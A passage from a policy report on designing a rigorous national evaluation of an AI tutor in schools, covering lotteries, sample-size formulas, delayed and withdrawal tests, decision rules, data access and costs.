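| Requiring three right answers in a row, without AI | Little or none | Moderate: large trial, but only one lesson |
| Adding general study-strategy prompts | Little or none | Weak: one trial |
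| Offering help unasked | More use, unclear effect on learning | Weak: one small direct trial |
| Matching problems to the student's level | Small gain, mainly for beginners | Moderate: one five-month trial with volunteers |
| Teaching students to use AI as a tutor | Helpful | Weak to moderate: one university course |
| Advising human tutors during sessions | Small gain, larger with weaker tutors | Moderate: large trial, immediate tests only |
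| Withdrawing help over months | Probably helpful | **No direct test** |
| Bringing back old material after weeks | Probably helpful | **No direct test with an AI tutor** |
| Requiring students to explain a mistake before continuing | Possibly helpful | **No direct test with an AI tutor** |

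## How to evaluate a national pilot

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI tutor should gradually withdraw its help, because such a test needs many students and at least a school year. A national pilot has both, but a ministry can learn from the pilot only if it chooses the comparison groups and tests, and decides how it will respond to each possible result, before students start using the tutor. Most of the methods are standard, but AI tutors add some problems. For example, the product changes during the trial, and students can use other chatbots on their phones.

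### Choosing the comparison groups

Regular exercises with quick marking raise scores even without AI, so a ministry that compares the tutor only with usual teaching can't tell whether it needs AI. At least one group should use practice software without AI.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Practice software vs usual teaching | Regular exercises, quick marking and the time set aside for them |
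| Software with a guided tutor vs usual teaching | The whole package the ministry may buy |
| Software with a guided tutor vs the same software without AI | What the AI adds |
| Software with a general-purpose chatbot vs software with a guided tutor | The effect of guidance instead of direct answers |
| Software with a general-purpose chatbot vs the same software without AI | Whether easy access to answers harms learning |

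A pilot can isolate the AI's effect only if the groups with and without it are otherwise treated the same, as they were in the NUMI trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues but not in the Khanmigo trial. Teachers in both groups should therefore get the same training. The What Works Clearinghouse rejects any finding where something other than the programme being tested is present for everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

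Giving one group a general-purpose chatbot raises an ethical problem, because the best estimate from Türkiye is that such a chatbot lowers exam scores. But many students already use one for homework, and without this group a ministry can't find out whether the guidance is worth paying for. A reasonable compromise is to leave the chatbot out of the year-long pilot and test it for a few weeks with older students. They and their parents should consent, the work should not count towards grades, and teachers should cover the topic again afterwards. This short trial would miss any dependence that takes months to develop, but it would show whether guidance makes an immediate difference.

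### Deciding by lottery which schools start first

A phased rollout lets a ministry serve every school and still have a comparison group. Half the schools, chosen by lottery, start in the first year and the others start later. Training and equipment usually take time to reach every school anyway, so the lottery may only change the order in which schools start.

If the later schools all start after a year, the comparison group disappears and researchers can't measure longer-term effects. The later schools could instead begin with only their next intake. Suppose half the schools give the tutor to their tenth-graders in September 2027. A year later, the other schools give it to their new tenth-graders, while their eleventh-graders continue without it. Researchers can then compare both groups of 2027 tenth-graders up to their final exams in 2030. One year group in the later schools never gets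 the official tutor, which is acceptable while nobody knows whether it helps or harms.

Two easier designs are much weaker, and the Clearinghouse accepts neither. A ministry could give the tutor to everyone and compare this year's tenth-graders with last year's, but that has the same weakness as Maine's laptop study. It could also try the tutor in one region and compare that region with another, but any other difference between the two could explain the result.

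Researchers should group schools with similar exam results, size and language of instruction, and then hold the lottery within each group. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the analysis plan for a trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, shows how much this can help. Differences between classes accounted for 35% of the variation in students' starting scores overall, but only about 7% among classes in the same school and grade. Fab AI therefore held the lottery within each school and grade.

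Students should take the first test before anyone knows which schools will get the AI tutor. Otherwise some students may try harder than others, and keen parents may move their children to a school that will get it. The main analysis should include only students who were enrolled before the announcement.

If every school already has the tutor, a ministry can still use a lottery to decide which students get encouragement or guidance. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, includes this option. But encouragement is a poor substitute for a comparison group without the tutor. In the Chilean university course, emails raised chatbot use by 11 percentage points. With a difference that small, a trial needs about 80 times as many students as one where everyone in one group uses the tutor and no one in the other does.

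### How many schools the pilot needs

Before choosing a sample, a ministry should decide how small an effect would still matter to it. For a trial that assigns whole schools, the smallest effect it can reliably detect, in SD, is:

2.8 × √[ r(1 − R²) / (P(1 − P)J) + (1 − r)(1 − R²) / (P(1 − P)Jn) ]

Here J is the number of schools, n is the number of students tested in each, and P is the share of schools that get the tutor. r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and R² is the share of the variation that earlier scores explain. The formula is equivalent to the one J-PAL gives for trials that assign groups, with an adjustment for earlier scores. The 2.8 reflects the conventional 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and 80% chance of finding a real one.

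The first part under the root comes from differences between schools, and only more schools can reduce it. The second comes from differences between students, and shrinks as researchers test more of them. Estonia has about 154 upper secondary schools. With half of them tutored, 50 students tested in each, r = 0.15 and R² = 0.5, the calculation is:

2.8 × √[ 0.075 / 38.5 + 0.425 / 1,925 ] = 2.8 × √0.00217 ≈ 0.13 SD

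The first part accounts for nearly all of the 0.00217. Testing 128 students in each school, roughly the number Estonia invited, would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 0.130 to 0.126 SD. The next table uses the same assumptions.

| Design | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 154 schools, half with the tutor | 0.13 SD |
| 154 schools, three-quarters with the tutor | 0.15 SD |
| 154 schools divided among three versions, comparing any two | 0.16 SD |
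| 154 schools divided among four versions, comparing any two | 0.18 SD |
| About 730 schools, half with the tutor | 0.06 SD |
| About 3,700 students, assigned individually within schools | 0.06 SD |

*How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2022) reviewed 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD in randomized trials, with smaller effects in large programmes than in small ones. A pilot in 154 schools could easily fail to detect a gain of that size.

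Sierra Leone's trial had 48 classrooms of about 30 students, and Fab AI calculated that the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.257 SD. The standard formula for classroom-randomized trials gives the same figure if the intraclass correlation (r) is 0.07 and covariates explain none of the variance in scores (R² = 0). *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that the trial found a gain of 0.258 SD. By the same calculation, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true gain of 0.10 SD. Small trials that do find an effect tend to overstate it, because only a large estimate is statistically significant in a small sample.

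Low take-up makes a tutor's effect harder to detect. J-PAL calculates that if only half of the group offered the tutor use it, and nobody else does, the trial needs four times the sample it would need with full take-up. At Estonia's 29% monthly use, an average effect of 0.13 SD would require a gain of about 0.45 SD among users, which few programmes achieve. J-PAL advises planners to estimate take-up realistically or, if anything, too low.

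A trial that assigns the tutor to individual students needs about 3,700 students, while one that assigns it to whole schools needs 36,500 students in 730 schools. The first needs fewer because students with and without the tutor attend the same school. However, students without the tutor can then benefit from classmates who have it, which would make the trial understate the tutor's effect.

The best use of 154 schools is probably to combine the two methods. A ministry would give practice software to half the schools, chosen by lottery, and within those 77 schools switch on the AI tutor for half the students, also chosen by lottery. Comparing schools shows whether the package beats usual teaching, and can detect effects as small as about 0.13 SD. Comparing students within the 77 schools shows what the AI adds, and with 3,850 students can detect effects as small as about 0.06 SD. Spillover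 should be limited if students practise on their own accounts during lessons. The 3ie (2019) manual on sample sizes has formulas for both kinds of lottery, so the ministry can repeat these calculations with its own exam data.

### What to measure, and when

A single exam at the end of the year can't distinguish a lasting gain from a temporary one, so the pilot needs several tests.

| Time | What researchers measure |
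|---|---|
| Before the lottery result | An unassisted test, a persistence task and a survey of chatbot use |
| During the year | Take-up, and scores on work done with the tutor |
| At the end of a unit | An unassisted test |
| Four to eight weeks later | A delayed test with both familiar and new kinds of problem |
| One month late in the year | Work with the tutor switched off |
| A year later | The national exam, or another delayed test |

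The report on the pilot should present students' scores with the tutor and without it separately, never as an average. If scores with the tutor rise while scores without it fall, the tutor is probably doing the students' work. If neither changes, students may be ignoring the tutor.

New kinds of problem show whether students understood a method or only memorized its steps. For example, evaluators could ask students who have practised taking 15% off a $40 shirt to find the original price of a shirt that costs $34 after the same discount. Adding 15% to $34 gives the wrong answer, so students have to understand that $34 is 85% of the original price.

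The choice of test can decide the result. The Clearinghouse rejects tests that favour one group for reasons other than learning, such as a reading test with passages that only the tutored students have seen. It also never counts a test as independent if the developer of the product being evaluated wrote it. National exams are the safest choice because the supplier did not design them and students take them anyway. They may be too broad to detect what students learned in one unit, so a pilot also needs narrower tests written by people who don't work for the supplier.

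Each test needs enough questions to measure a skill. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) says that a single question is generally too narrow, and the most encouraging NUMI result came from one question. The protocol also excludes tests that individual teachers or schools write, because their content and marking vary.

Both groups must take the tests in the same way, preferably on paper or on locked computers. This could be a problem for the tests of memory and critical thinking that OpenAI delivers through ChatGPT. Tutored students would take them in a familiar program, and the comparison group might not have access to it.

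Researchers should measure persistence with a separate task. Students could work without devices for 20 minutes on a few hard but solvable problems, free to switch to easier ones at any time. Researchers would record how long they try before switching. In another session, students could answer easy questions with a chatbot open, similar to Storm and colleagues' experiment with Google. The share of questions they try before asking the chatbot would show whether they are still willing to think for themselves. Both tasks are artificial, so a small difference on either would be weak evidence by itself.

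### Taking the tutor away for a month

The most direct way to detect dependence is to switch the tutor off long enough that students have to learn something new without it.

Late in the school year, the ministry could switch off the tutor for four weeks while all groups study the same new topic. Students would take a short unassisted test after the first week and another after the fourth. In the combined design, the classmates who had the same software without AI are the natural comparison group, because the shutdown changes nothing for them.

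Suppose the comparison students average 60 points on both tests. If the formerly tutored students score 54 after the first week and 59 after the fourth, they needed time to adjust but had largely recovered. If they score 54 both times, the tutor has probably left them less able to learn alone. If they score 63, they may have learned study habits that work without the tutor.

Researchers also need to know what students do at home during the month without the tutor. Some will use ChatGPT for their homework, which could hide a loss of skill that a supervised test would show. A rise in their use of other chatbots would be a sign that they had become less willing to work alone. The month should not fall just before an important exam, and teachers should know about it in advance.

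Few trials follow students after they have lost access to a tutor. The Khanmigo trial did so almost by accident, because some students moved up from a grade with Khanmigo to one without it. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a year later these students were 0.06 SD ahead of students who had never had it, with a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.18. That range includes both a small loss and a useful lasting gain, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between them. A planned withdrawal of the tutor from several thousand students would give a much more precise estimate.

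### Deciding in advance what each result means

After a ministry has spent money on a tutor, it can treat almost any result as a reason to continue, for example by counting high use as success and low use as a reason to wait. Written rules make it harder to reinterpret results this way. The numbers below are suggestions, and a ministry could choose others if it does so before seeing the results. "Regular use" here means that at least half the students offered the tutor use it in at least half of school weeks.

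| Result | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use; the delayed-test interval is wholly above zero; students do no worse during the withdrawal month | Learning | Expand if the gain justifies the cost |
| Regular use; students score clearly lower without the tutor, or give up clearly sooner, than the comparison group | Dependence | Stop, or change the tutor and test it again |
| Regular use; the delayed-test interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10 SD; no sign of dependence | Little effect | Choose the cheaper option |
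| Less than regular use; the average effect is near zero | Non-use | Change how schools offer the tutor, or end the programme |
| The interval includes both a worthwhile gain and a serious loss | Unclear | Continue the trial without expanding |

A tutor could raise delayed-test scores and still make students less willing to work alone. Under these rules that counts as dependence, even though the students have learned more. The ministry might then keep the tutor for some lessons and require more work without it.

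Concluding that a tutor has little effect requires a precise trial. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) warns against confusing "absence of evidence" with "evidence of absence". With 154 schools, the confidence interval extends about 0.09 SD on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would barely rule out gains and losses of 0.10 SD. Ruling out effects of 0.05 SD would take about 510 schools. The comparison within schools is precise enough to rule out effects that small, since its interval extends only about 0.04 SD either way.

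Low use can hide harm. If 10% of students use the tutor and each loses 0.5 SD, the average loss is only 0.05 SD, which the comparison between schools would probably miss. So if a pilot finds no effect because few students used the tutor, that does not show the tutor is safe for students who use it heavily. To find out, researchers would have to run another trial in which most students given the tutor use it.

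A ministry should also judge the quality of the trial separately from its result. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, rates how secure each finding is on a scale from zero to five padlocks. The rating does not depend on whether the programme worked (EEF, 2019). A ministry should give more weight to a disappointing result with five padlocks than to an exciting result with only one.

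### What can spoil the trial

The most obvious problem is other chatbots, which students in both groups will use. Researchers can measure that use with anonymous surveys and with tasks that students do both at home and under supervision. If homework scores rise much more than supervised scores, outside help is a likely explanation.

The tutor may also change during the trial, as Khanmigo did. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb point out in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that a tool may look different by the time its evaluation appears. A ministry could require the supplier to keep one version for the whole year, but students would then miss improvements, and the results would apply to an outdated product.

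Ideally, the rules for when the tutor gives answers would stay the same throughout the pilot, though the supplier could still correct errors and safety problems. The supplier should record the date of every change. Researchers can also send the tutor the same few hundred student messages each week to check whether it starts revealing more of the answers. If the supplier wants to make a major change, choosing by lottery which schools get it first would turn the update into a small trial.

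Students who leave the programme because they have improved can also distort the results. Oreopoulos and Low checked the effect of counting only students still in the remedial sessions. The tutored students in that smaller sample had started 0.09 SD behind the comparison students, twice the gap in the full sample. Researchers should therefore keep testing everyone they originally assigned and include them all in the analysis, as EEF's *Evaluation glossary* recommends.

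Some students will still miss the tests. Under a rule set in the Sierra Leone plan before the results came in, Fab AI would calculate how far their absence could have changed the result if the share of missing students differed between the groups by more than 10 percentage points. It also planned to analyse everyone who took the final test and, separately, only those who took both tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,637 and 1,423 students for these two analyses. Publishing both makes it harder to choose the more favourable one.

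Letting the supplier control the data is a less visible risk. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* states that students were building conceptual understanding in more than 90% of conversations. Oreopoulos and Low found a mathematical question or a step of reasoning in 14.5% of messages to Khanmigo. The studies differ in setting and in what they counted, so both figures could be right. But a ministry can't judge such a figure unless independent researchers can read a sample of the chats and apply their own definitions.

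The contract should therefore give the evaluators complete usage records and let them publish without the supplier's approval. It could also copy a safeguard from Sierra Leone's trial, in which a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, scored the tests and the evaluators could use only its final scores. However, Fab AI wrote up that trial's results with Google, and the registry lists neither the data nor the analysis code as public.

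Suppliers will sometimes accept stricter terms. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), from the non-profit Accelerate, describes independent evaluations of AI tools with about 21,000 students in 14 American states. The suppliers agreed to take part before they knew the results, and Accelerate has promised to publish a summary of every study. The studies compare users with similar non-users instead of assigning the tools by lottery, so they provide weaker evidence than a national pilot could. A government buying accounts for a whole country has enough bargaining power to demand at least the same openness.

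### Message logs, privacy and results by attainment

When test scores show that a tutor failed, message logs help explain why. If evaluators matched the logs to students' exercises, as in the Khanmigo trial, they could distinguish students who copy answers from those who get stuck in a long series of questions.

These chats can also contain family problems, health worries or comments about a teacher. Consent to use the tutor should be separate from consent to let researchers read the chats, and refusing to share chats should not affect a student's access or grades. A body such as the national statistics office could replace names with codes and link the chats to test scores. If identifying details were also removed from the messages, researchers could see what a student wrote and scored without knowing who the student was. Teachers and the supplier would not need the linked records.

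Students who refuse to share their chats with the tutor can stay in the main analysis, because the estimate of its effect on test scores does not depend on the chats. The trial in Sierra Leone excluded students under 13, who could not use Gemini. A ministry that plans to include younger pupils would need evidence from that age group, since older students may be better at noticing when the tutor is wrong or when they are relying on it too much.

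Evaluators should report results separately for students with low, middle and high starting scores, because a small average gain could come from strong students learning more while weak students fall behind. The Sierra Leone plan also included a comparison of students with better and worse English, because poor readers might struggle with written explanations. Evaluators should choose a few such groups in advance to limit chance findings.

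### Costs, registration and stopping rules

The cost of an AI tutor includes teachers' time, training, devices and support as well as user accounts. A ministry should compare the extra cost of the AI with the extra learning it produces. Suppose practice software costs $10 per student and raises scores by 0.12 SD, while the same software with AI costs $30 and raises them by 0.15 SD. The whole package costs $2 per hundredth of an SD, but the AI adds $20 for only 0.03 SD more, or almost $7 per hundredth. Whether that is good value depends on what else the money could buy. Oreopoulos and Low note that intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student.

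Before the lottery, the evaluators should publish a plan that names the main test, the date of each measurement, the groups they will compare and the decision rules. They can still explore other results later, but readers will be able to see which ones they chose after looking at the data. Fab AI completed its plan before it had access to the final scores and promised to explain any departure from it. For a national pilot, the plan should also name who will apply the decision rules, because a minister who has already announced a success will find it hard to apply them.

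The plan also needs rules for stopping early. An independent committee could check unassisted scores once, after the first term, without showing them to the ministry or the supplier. Testing for harm twice at the usual 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, so the early check should use a stricter level, such as 1%. In the comparison between schools, an estimated loss of about 0.12 SD would be enough to stop the trial.

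A serious safety problem, such as harmful advice to students in distress, should stop the tutor immediately, regardless of test scores. Good early scores should not end the trial or bring forward the national rollout, because the delayed tests and the withdrawal month would not have happened yet.
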